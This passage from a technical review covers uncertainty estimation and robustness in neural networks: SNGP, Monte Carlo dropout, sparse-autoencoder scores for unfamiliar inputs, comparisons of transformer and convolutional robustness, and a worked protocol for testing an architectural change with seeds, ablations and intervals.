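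For an example with two classes and therefore a single logit, imagine that 100 training pictures all have the same final vector, and that 92 have the label "cat" and 8 "dog". The fitted logit for "cat" at that point is about 2.18. The $p(1-p)$ terms add up to 9.1, so at a distance $d$ from the training pictures the logit and its variance are

$$g=2.18\,e^{-d^2/2},\qquad v=1-\frac{9.1}{10.1}\,e^{-d^2}.$$

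A new picture at distance 0 has a logit of 2.18 with a variance of 0.10, and the probability of "cat" is 89%. At distance 3, the logit is 0.02 and the variance is almost 1, so the probability is just over 50%. An ordinary output layer could have become more confident over the same distance.

### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP in a BERT model that had to match each request to one of 150 services. Some test requests belonged to none of these services. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is high when a detector finds most of the unfamiliar requests with few false alarms.

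| Method | ECE (lower is better) | AUPR (higher is better) | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.024 | 0.757 | 10 ms |
| Ten runs with dropout | 0.021 | 0.799 | 86 ms |
| Ten separately trained models | 0.013 | 0.862 | 84 ms |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.037 | 0.733 | 17 ms |
| Gaussian-process output only | 0.075 | 0.831 | 19 ms |
| SNGP | 0.014 | 0.880 | 17 ms |

SNGP detected unfamiliar requests better than an ensemble of ten models, in a fifth of the time. Its AUROC was 96.9%, compared with 89.7% for ordinary BERT. Each of its two changes did less well alone and made calibration worse. SNGP mainly helps a model recognise inputs it may get wrong, and does less to improve its answers. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced the calibration error on corrupted pictures from 0.153 to 0.090 but raised accuracy only from 72.9% to 74.6%, while the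 ensemble reached 77.9%.

The result for BERT is stronger than the theory behind it. Spectral normalisation alone does not guarantee that a transformer preserves distances, because dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The theorem also shows only that a network preserves the distances between its inputs, which does not make a distance between pixels or embeddings reflect a difference in meaning.

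Plex, a 2022 design, added new last layers and efficient ensembling to large pretrained transformers for images and text. The models in an efficient ensemble share most of their weights, with a small adjustment for each model. This saves memory, but the ensemble still takes more computation than a single model. Scale and pretraining can improve reliability on their own, so isolating the effect of the additions requires a comparison with the same pretrained model without them.

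Detecting unfamiliar inputs is harder for a model that writes text than for one that sorts requests. With the 1,024 random features that Liu and colleagues used, the matrix in the variance formula has about a million entries for each class. Treating each token in a 128,000-token vocabulary as a class would require 134 billion entries, unless the tokens shared a matrix. Uncertainty about the next token is also ambiguous, because a model may give similar probabilities to two equally good words even when the content of its answer is not in doubt.

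### Leaving dropout on

Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input many times and treat disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty. This method requires no new parts. In the BERT test, it improved detection somewhat but took eight times as much computation.

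Leaving dropout on at inference can also sharply reduce accuracy. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) tested 19 transformers with up to about 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned each on 800 true-or-false items, half about facts in a passage and half about how an everyday scene continues, then ran 200 further items 100 times each. With the usual dropout rate of 10%, the accuracy of a RoBERTa model already specialised for answering questions fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing. ALBERT fell from 64.0% to 48.9%, and one DeBERTa model from 80.0% to 70.0%.

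Ten of the 19 models became less accurate, about as many as one would expect if dropout were equally likely to help or harm. Averaged over all models, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on facts and 1.6 on continuations. The main danger is that accuracy collapses in a few models, and Caiado and Hahsler found that size did not predict which ones.

They also scored every run separately, whereas Monte Carlo dropout normally averages the runs before choosing an answer. Combining runs can make a large difference to accuracy. If every item has an independent 60% chance of a correct answer in each run, accuracy per run is 60%, but a majority vote over 100 runs is right about 97% of the time. If the same 60% of items are right in every run, accuracy stays at 60% after voting. The reported figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

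Caiado and Hahsler conclude that dropout harms factual recall much more than reasoning, but accuracy on their reasoning test, which used continuations, had little room to fall. It was 50.8% without dropout and stayed near 50% at a dropout rate of 60%. Average accuracy on facts dropped to 53.3% at that rate.

The benchmark measures whether predictions stay stable under dropout, not whether dropout gives a useful warning. A useful warning requires more disagreement between runs on wrong answers or unfamiliar inputs than on the rest, and the benchmark tested neither calibration nor unfamiliar inputs. GPT-Neo had exactly the same accuracy in every run. If its answers never changed, disagreement between runs could not reveal any of its mistakes.

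### Counting active features

A separate program can also monitor a language model's internal values. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits each internal vector into a few active features from a long list. For a vector $x$, it computes

$$z=\max(0,\,Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=Dz.$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ close to $x$ while penalising large feature strengths $z$, so most features are zero for any one token. An unfamiliar input tends to activate more features, or to have a vector that the features cannot reconstruct well. The energy score combines both signs:

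$$F(x)=\frac{\|x-Dz\|^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is active in that data. A feature that is active 1% of the time adds 4.6 to the score if it now has strength 1, while one that is active half the time adds nothing.

Suresh and colleagues first trained a 25-million-parameter model on simple children's stories without typos. The model read single characters, so typos could not change how a tokeniser split the words. When every word contained a typo, the model activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text. This is compatible with the shrinking vectors that Kang and colleagues found, because a short vector can still need many weak features to describe it.

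The energy score separated clean stories from stories with typos in 80% of the words almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.9%. With typos in 20% of the words, its AUROC was 81.5%. The Mahalanobis distance, an older measure of how far a vector is from typical ones, reached 76.2% on the same test, and the entropy of the model's predictions reached 57.3%.

The autoencoder's training data contained no typos, Shakespeare or modern poetry. Shakespeare and modern poetry also averaged higher scores than the stories (600 and 558, compared with 528), although the scores for poetry overlapped more with those for the stories. In Llama 3.1 8B, a program that used only the number of extra features told successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) from failed ones with 68% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. So the signal responds to several kinds of shift, but the best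 threshold depended on the type and strength of the shift. An operator who sets the threshold using typos can't assume it will work for other kinds.

Typos in Llama 3.1's input were also harder to detect, probably because its training data contained many of them. Still, typos in 5% of the words lowered its MMLU accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% and raised the number of active features. This relation between accuracy and active features is an average over many questions, so it does not show that the score identifies which questions the model gets wrong.

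The autoencoder is added to the model and does not change its architecture. For Llama 3.1, the part that finds the features has 268 million weights, about 3% as many as the model.

### From a score to an abstention

A threshold can let an operator flag text with many typos while accepting most clean text. Suresh and colleagues set thresholds at one or more standard deviations above the average score for clean text. At two standard deviations, the program accepted 97.7% of clean texts and flagged 99.8% of those with typos in 80% of the words.

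In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 900 are clean and 100 are full of typos. The model answers 90% of the clean questions correctly but only 40% of those with typos, and within each group the score is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The model abstains when the score is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
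| None | 1,000 | 100% | 150 | 15.0% |
| 3 standard deviations | 910 | 91% | 97 | 10.6% |
| 2 standard deviations | 880 | 88% | 88 | 10.0% |
| 1 standard deviation | 767 | 77% | 77 | 10.0% |

Two standard deviations is a good threshold here. Tightening it to one rejects another 113 clean questions without improving the error rate, because the remaining mistakes are ordinary ones on familiar text. To get the error rate below 10%, the operator would need a different signal that identifies those mistakes, such as low confidence in the answer.

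### The same architecture can detect well or badly

Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting likely mistakes require different signals. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detection methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. The table shows the AUROC of three detectors for different comparisons.

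| Detector | Correctly classified vs unfamiliar | Misclassified vs unfamiliar | Correctly classified vs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| Feature statistics from many layers (GRAM) | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

The softmax probability is a good way to find the network's mistakes, but it often fails to distinguish difficult familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. GRAM detects unfamiliar pictures equally well whether or not the network classified the familiar ones correctly, and its score contains no information about mistakes. An operator who wants warnings about both mistakes and unfamiliar pictures could use both detectors.

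How well these detection methods work depends heavily on how the network was trained. Among versions of ResNet-50, average detection improved with accuracy up to the original's 76.2%, then declined slightly in versions with more advanced training. Most of the less accurate networks had undergone adversarial training, which narrows the gaps between logits, so training a network to resist attacks can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Some methods that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two pictures, compress the network's internal features and increase the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

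The best detector also changed from one version of ResNet-50 to another. The pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Only the kind of unfamiliar image explained more, at 34%. Several leading detectors did best, or nearly so, on the original version, probably because their designers had developed them on it. GRAM and some distance-based methods were more consistent.

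Krumpl and colleagues report that a preliminary check on image transformers supports their main findings. They also agree with an earlier suggestion that researchers have implicitly tuned detectors to convolutional networks, which could explain why image transformers are often worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs despite their higher accuracy. When a transformer scores poorly at detection, it may therefore make sense to try a different detector before changing the architecture.

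## How can one tell whether the architecture made the difference?

Two networks with different architectures usually also differ in size, training data, length of training and how carefully they were tuned. Any of these can change how a network handles unexpected inputs. Researchers have argued since 2021 about whether image transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, and the answer has changed several times, mostly because of differences that had little to do with attention or convolution.

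### Transformers against convolutional networks

In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) compared published transformers with BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets, and concluded that transformers are inherently more robust. Both kinds had been trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and then on standard ImageNet. A transformer with 305 million parameters and a BiT network with 388 million had almost the same ordinary accuracy (85.2% and 84.7%), but the transformer scored 4.3 times as high on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A.

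That looks like a fair match, but the transformers were trained with dropout and a different optimiser. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so it may be unusually hard for other ResNets. In a test with altered backgrounds, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 22.3%, the transformer 20.0% and BiT 3.8%. The two convolutional networks were therefore 18.5 points apart, while the transformer was only 2.3 points below the ResNet-50.

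Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, varied the amount of pretraining data. With 1.3 million pictures, transformers were less robust than similar-sized ResNets to corruptions and unfamiliar styles, and making them larger did not help. With 300 million, they were more robust to most corruptions. On ImageNet-A, they overtook the ResNets only with 300 million pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the large lead Paul and Chen found for transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Details of the evaluation, such as image resolution, may explain the discrepancy. Under adversarial attack, transformers did better than ResNets even with the smallest training set.

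*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compared a ResNet-50 with a transformer that had 88% as many parameters. In each row of the table, both networks had the same training data. The figures are accuracy on ordinary pictures, then average accuracy on four natural shifts.

| Training pictures | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 87.0 → 42.4 | 71.3 → 25.6 |
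| 1.2 million, from ImageNet | 95.6 → 50.5 | 94.2 → 47.4 |
| 1.2 million, from mixed sources | 90.8 → 65.5 | 82.3 → 46.4 |
| 2.4 million, from mixed sources | 92.7 → 70.2 | 87.8 → 57.6 |
| 12 million, from ImageNet-21k and ImageNet | 93.9 → 53.8 | 95.7 → 54.3 |

The transformer catches up with the ResNet only in the last row of the table. But transformers did better when Feuer and colleagues surveyed more than 650 public models. Of the 100 most robust on ImageNet's full set of classes, 60 were transformers, although the survey included 385 convolutional networks and only 204 transformers. Public models also differ in size, data and training, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of architecture. Feuer and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to newer transformer designs. One of these, GC-ViT, closed most of the gap between the standard transformer and the ResNet. After training on about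 120,000 pictures, it scored 39.5% on shifted pictures, compared with 25.6% for the standard transformer and 42.4% for the ResNet.

The largest recent comparison favours convolution. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks, with 5 to 90 million parameters, on six small image datasets, using two kinds of adversarial training and three fine-tuning schedules. The researchers tested the results on clean images, common corruptions and three kinds of attack, which gave 7,200 measurements. With the longest schedule, a convolutional network came first on all six datasets. The best network overall was ConvNeXt, whose accuracy averaged about 66% across all datasets and types of test.

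The training recipe mattered here too. TRADES, one of the two training methods, balances accuracy on clean pictures against stability under attack. It helped convolutional networks and convolution-transformer hybrids but made no difference on average to transformers, so part of convolution's lead depends on the choice of method. The ranking also changed with the length of training. Networks that had already trained on attacked images took the top three places with 5 passes through the data, but the best of them came ninth with 50. The 40 networks also differed in pretraining, and none was large by current standards.

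These results support narrow claims, such as that an ordinary image transformer trained from scratch on a million images or fewer will probably perform worse than a ResNet-50 under natural shifts. They do not support a general ranking of the two architectures.

### When accuracy leaves the line

Miller and colleagues found that a network's accuracy on ordinary data often predicts its accuracy on shifted data. Similarly, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that networks that ranked higher on clean images generally ranked higher on altered ones.

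The two ResNet-50 rows with 1.2 million pictures are a clear exception. Mixed sources lowered ordinary accuracy by 5 points and raised shifted accuracy by 15, with no change of architecture. The expected line through the ImageNet version, drawn on the usual log-odds scale with a slope of 1, would predict 32% shifted accuracy for the mixed-source version, which scored 65.5%. That is 34 points of effective robustness from data alone. If the mixed-source version had also had a new kind of attention, it would have been easy to credit the attention for the gain.

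A baseline for effective robustness should therefore come from networks with the same training data. Even that may not be enough, because Feuer and colleagues report that some newer designs depart from the linear trend on some shifts when the pretraining data is the same. They mainly measure average shifted accuracy, because the networks they compare were trained on many different datasets. This measure is easier to interpret, but a network that is better at everything also scores higher on it, so it makes sense to report ordinary accuracy as well.

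### Changing attention on purpose

Comparing finished networks can't show which part of a network makes it robust. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) tested one part directly by changing the structure of attention and checking whether robustness changed too.

Ponnock's experiment used as its teacher a small image transformer that had learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Some students started from the teacher's weights. Others started from random weights and learned to copy the teacher's attention maps while developing their own internal features. These students copied the maps almost perfectly but were less robust to natural shifts than those that inherited the weights. Ponnock measured robustness as shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy. He also calls this ratio effective robustness, although it is not the difference from a fitted baseline. In three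 pairs of runs, the gap was 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 points.

Ponnock then added a training penalty from *Robustifying Token Attention* that discourages different patches from attending to the same places. At the strongest of four settings, the penalty reduced this overlap by 0.025, about half the difference between the two groups of students. The sharpness of attention barely changed. Before training anything, he had decided to count only differences in robustness of at least one point.

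The penalty did not clearly improve robustness. Compared with unpenalised students of equal ordinary accuracy, the average changes at the four settings, from weakest to strongest, were −0.3, +0.8, +0.2 and 0.0 points. A second way of matching accuracy gave −0.6, +0.8, −0.4 and −0.6. These changes are all within one point and show no trend. But each average comes from only three seeds, and the 95% intervals extend 2.6 to 7.7 points either side, so an effect of a few points remains possible. The penalty is also part of training, not the architecture, and it could push the overlap in only one direction. The result is evidence against assuming that more varied attention maps make a network more robust, at least in small models with 100 classes.

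Much of the original gap came from the length of training. An automatic rule had stopped the attention-copying students at epochs 145, 220 and 290, when their ordinary accuracy seemed to have levelled off but their robustness was still improving. After all three had trained for the full 300 epochs, the gaps were 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points. The choice of measure also matters, because longer training raised Ponnock's ratio but lowered effective robustness in the usual sense, relative to a fitted baseline.

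### Changes that do not survive a new codebase

Architectural changes often fail to help when other people implement them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 modifications in one codebase, with a baseline of 223 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function, or changes that added parameters or computation. Several others that helped had been invented in the same codebase. Faulty reimplementation was an obvious possible cause of the failures, so Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new versions were correct.

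Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger models. They trained a baseline and 19 modified versions with 1.2 billion parameters on the same 23 billion tokens, and averaged accuracy over 12 standard tests. The baseline scored 48.3%, and its standard deviation across three runs was 0.2 points. The table shows some of the results.

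| Change | Difference from baseline, in points |
|---|---|
| Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero | +0.9 |
| HybridNorm, which normalises before attention and after the feed-forward step | +0.7 |
| Normalised queries and keys | +0.5 |
| The same with a gate on the attention output | +0.3 |
| Subtracting a second set of attention weights | −0.5 |
| SSMax | −6.2 |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.1 |

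Only the Softpick and HybridNorm results remained significant after correcting for 19 comparisons. Without such a correction, 19 changes with no effect would have a 62% chance of producing at least one apparent success at the usual 5% level, if the tests were independent. The calculation overstates the certainty of even these two results, because it treats the spread between runs as known when three runs give only a rough estimate of it. Comparing the three Softpick runs with the three baseline runs using a test that allows for this uncertainty gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplied by 19, this is 0.10, which is not significant at the 5% level.

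SSMax did surprisingly badly in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Its prediction error was just 3% above the baseline's, but its accuracy fell by 6 points, and at 3 billion parameters it failed to train. Nakanishi had found a small improvement in training error, and Huang and colleagues had found only a slight loss. Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every model, and better settings might have fixed these problems. They also trained on 1,024-token texts and ran only ordinary tests, so they did not measure what SSMax is meant to improve. Their results are indirect but fairly strong evidence about robustness. If gains on ordinary tasks often disappear in a new codebase, gains on unexpected inputs probably do too, since those are usually measured on smaller models with fewer repetitions.

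### The same architecture can learn different rules

Two models with the same architecture can agree on ordinary data and disagree on unexpected inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every acceptable string was properly nested, such as "(())()", and every unacceptable string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets.

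All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of these kinds. Li and colleagues then tested the models on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of both brackets but is not properly nested. Some models accepted nearly all such strings, as they would if they were counting brackets, and others mostly rejected them. A third group judged them by the first symbol alone, though those models did not follow this rule on ordinary strings.

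No one-layer model learned to check nesting, so depth had an effect. But models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, favoured nesting in two-layer models and counting in three-layer ones. A comparison based on one run of each architecture could therefore easily reflect which rule each model happened to learn, rather than the effect of the architecture.

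Models with attention heads that tracked nesting on ordinary strings were more likely to check nesting on the new ones. But when Li and colleagues disabled such heads, they found that some had been suppressing the nesting rule. Attention maps can therefore help predict a model's behaviour without explaining it, and they are weak evidence that a mechanism works as its designer intended.

Copies of larger models also differ internally. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of language models with as many as 124 million parameters. They matched each attention head with the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Weight decay made the heads considerably more consistent across copies. The researchers did not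 test unexpected inputs, but their results suggest that disabling a middle-layer head in one copy may reveal little about other copies.

### What training data can and cannot do

Any architectural change should be compared with training on better data. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned an image transformer on 10,000 blurred pictures. Its accuracy on new blurred pictures rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, and its accuracy on clean ones hardly changed. This gain was larger than those from most of the attention changes for corrupted images, and it required no change to the architecture.

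But the improvement did not carry over to pictures with random noise. Likewise, training on noise helped with noise but not with blur. The experiment covered only two corruptions and 1,000 test pictures, so it can't show that such training never transfers. Training on Feuer and colleagues' mixed sources, by contrast, raised accuracy on natural shifts that the models had not been specifically trained for. Varied training data therefore seems to be a strong competitor to architectural changes, and a test of such a change should use kinds of damage that neither model has trained on.

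### A test from start to finish

Suppose an engineer believes that a gate on the attention output will stop a language model from abandoning a word for unrelated text when a prompt repeats that word thousands of times. Before training anything, the engineer writes down this failure, the proposed mechanism and the smallest gain worth having. The mechanism is that late copies of the word become false attention sinks, which a gated model should not develop. The smallest useful gain might be a one-percentage-point increase in the share of prompts continued correctly. Writing these down first makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result as a success at something else.

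The ordinary model should then have the same number of parameters, the same training text and the same amount of computation. A gate adds parameters, so the ordinary model should get equally many elsewhere, for example in extra attention heads. Otherwise the comparison may measure the effect of size, a problem that affected the five-way attention comparison on Imagenette. Some changes make an exact match impossible. For example, a looped model uses more computation than an ordinary one with the same number of parameters, so it should be compared with two ordinary models, one with the same number of parameters and one with the same amount of computation. Both sides should also finish their training schedules, because early stopping caused problems in Ponnock's first comparison. Another ordinary model, trained on some repeated words, would show whether a little extra data works as well as the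 gate, in which case the gate is hardly worth adding.

The baseline and the modified model need equal tuning. Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues mostly reused the baseline's settings for every change. This shows whether a change works without adjustment, but it favours the baseline if the settings were chosen for it. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tuned each network separately within a limit on computation, which gives slower networks fewer attempts. A reasonable compromise is to give each model the same number of attempts over equally wide ranges of settings and to report how much computation that took.

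Tuning should use ordinary text and perhaps one kind of repetition, such as single common words. The engineer keeps other kinds, such as repeated phrases, punctuation and computer code, only for the final test. Gao and colleagues' networks also did well on new pictures with the kind of damage they had trained on, so holding back a random share of the common words would not be enough. The final test should also include ordinary text and unrelated problems such as typos, in case the gate makes the model worse at handling them. Once the engineer has used the results to adjust the model, these inputs no longer count as unseen.

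Next, the engineer trains several pairs of models, one gated and one ordinary in each pair, with a different random seed for each pair. Imagine that in five pairs the gated model's advantage on the final test is 1.2, −0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 points. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.58. With five pairs, the 95% interval is

$$0.6\pm2.78\times\frac{0.58}{\sqrt5},$$

or about −0.1 to 1.3 points. The factor 2.78 comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of a standard deviation estimated from only five numbers.

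The result is inconclusive. The gate did better in four of the five pairs, but the interval includes both zero and gains above the one-point target. Reporting only the best pair would double the apparent gain. If the average and spread stayed the same, seven pairs would be enough to exclude zero, and 17 would narrow the interval to about 0.3 points either side. The engineer should choose the number of pairs in advance, because adding pairs until the interval excludes zero makes a false success more likely. Thousands of extra test prompts would measure these ten models more precisely but give no information about how an eleventh would turn out.

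Ablation means removing or disabling parts of a change to find out which parts matter. One version could keep the gate but prevent it from closing by more than half, and another could give the gate the same value for every input. If either version helps as much as the full gate, the proposed mechanism is probably wrong, even if the gain is real. The engineer should also count the false sinks and repeat the ablations in several of the trained models, because one model may not be typical.

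If anyone might exploit the failure deliberately, the test needs an attacker who knows about the gate and could, for example, search for repeated text that keeps it open. Attack programs normally use a model's own weights to find damaging inputs, and those inputs may do little to a different model. Bhojanapalli and colleagues applied image changes computed against transformers to ResNets, and vice versa. Accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points, although each network was vulnerable to changes computed against itself. A modified model would therefore look robust if the engineer only reused attacks on the old one. The attack must also be strong enough, because a weak attack can rank models differently from a strong one. With a medium amount of pretraining, ResNets resisted a one-step attack better than transformers did, but transformers resisted an eight-step attack better.

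The last step is to repeat the comparison in larger models. HybridNorm passed Zhao and colleagues' statistical test at 1.2 billion parameters but failed to train at 3 billion with all three seeds. The changes that had looked helpful at the smaller size ranked in an almost unrelated order at the larger size. Small models can also hide an effect, which probably happened in the gating pilot, where the gate had not learned to close. Testing three sizes would show whether the gain grows, stays stable or shrinks as models get larger. At the largest size, the engineer may be able to train only one pair of models, and would have to use the estimate of random variation from the smaller models and assume that it still applies.
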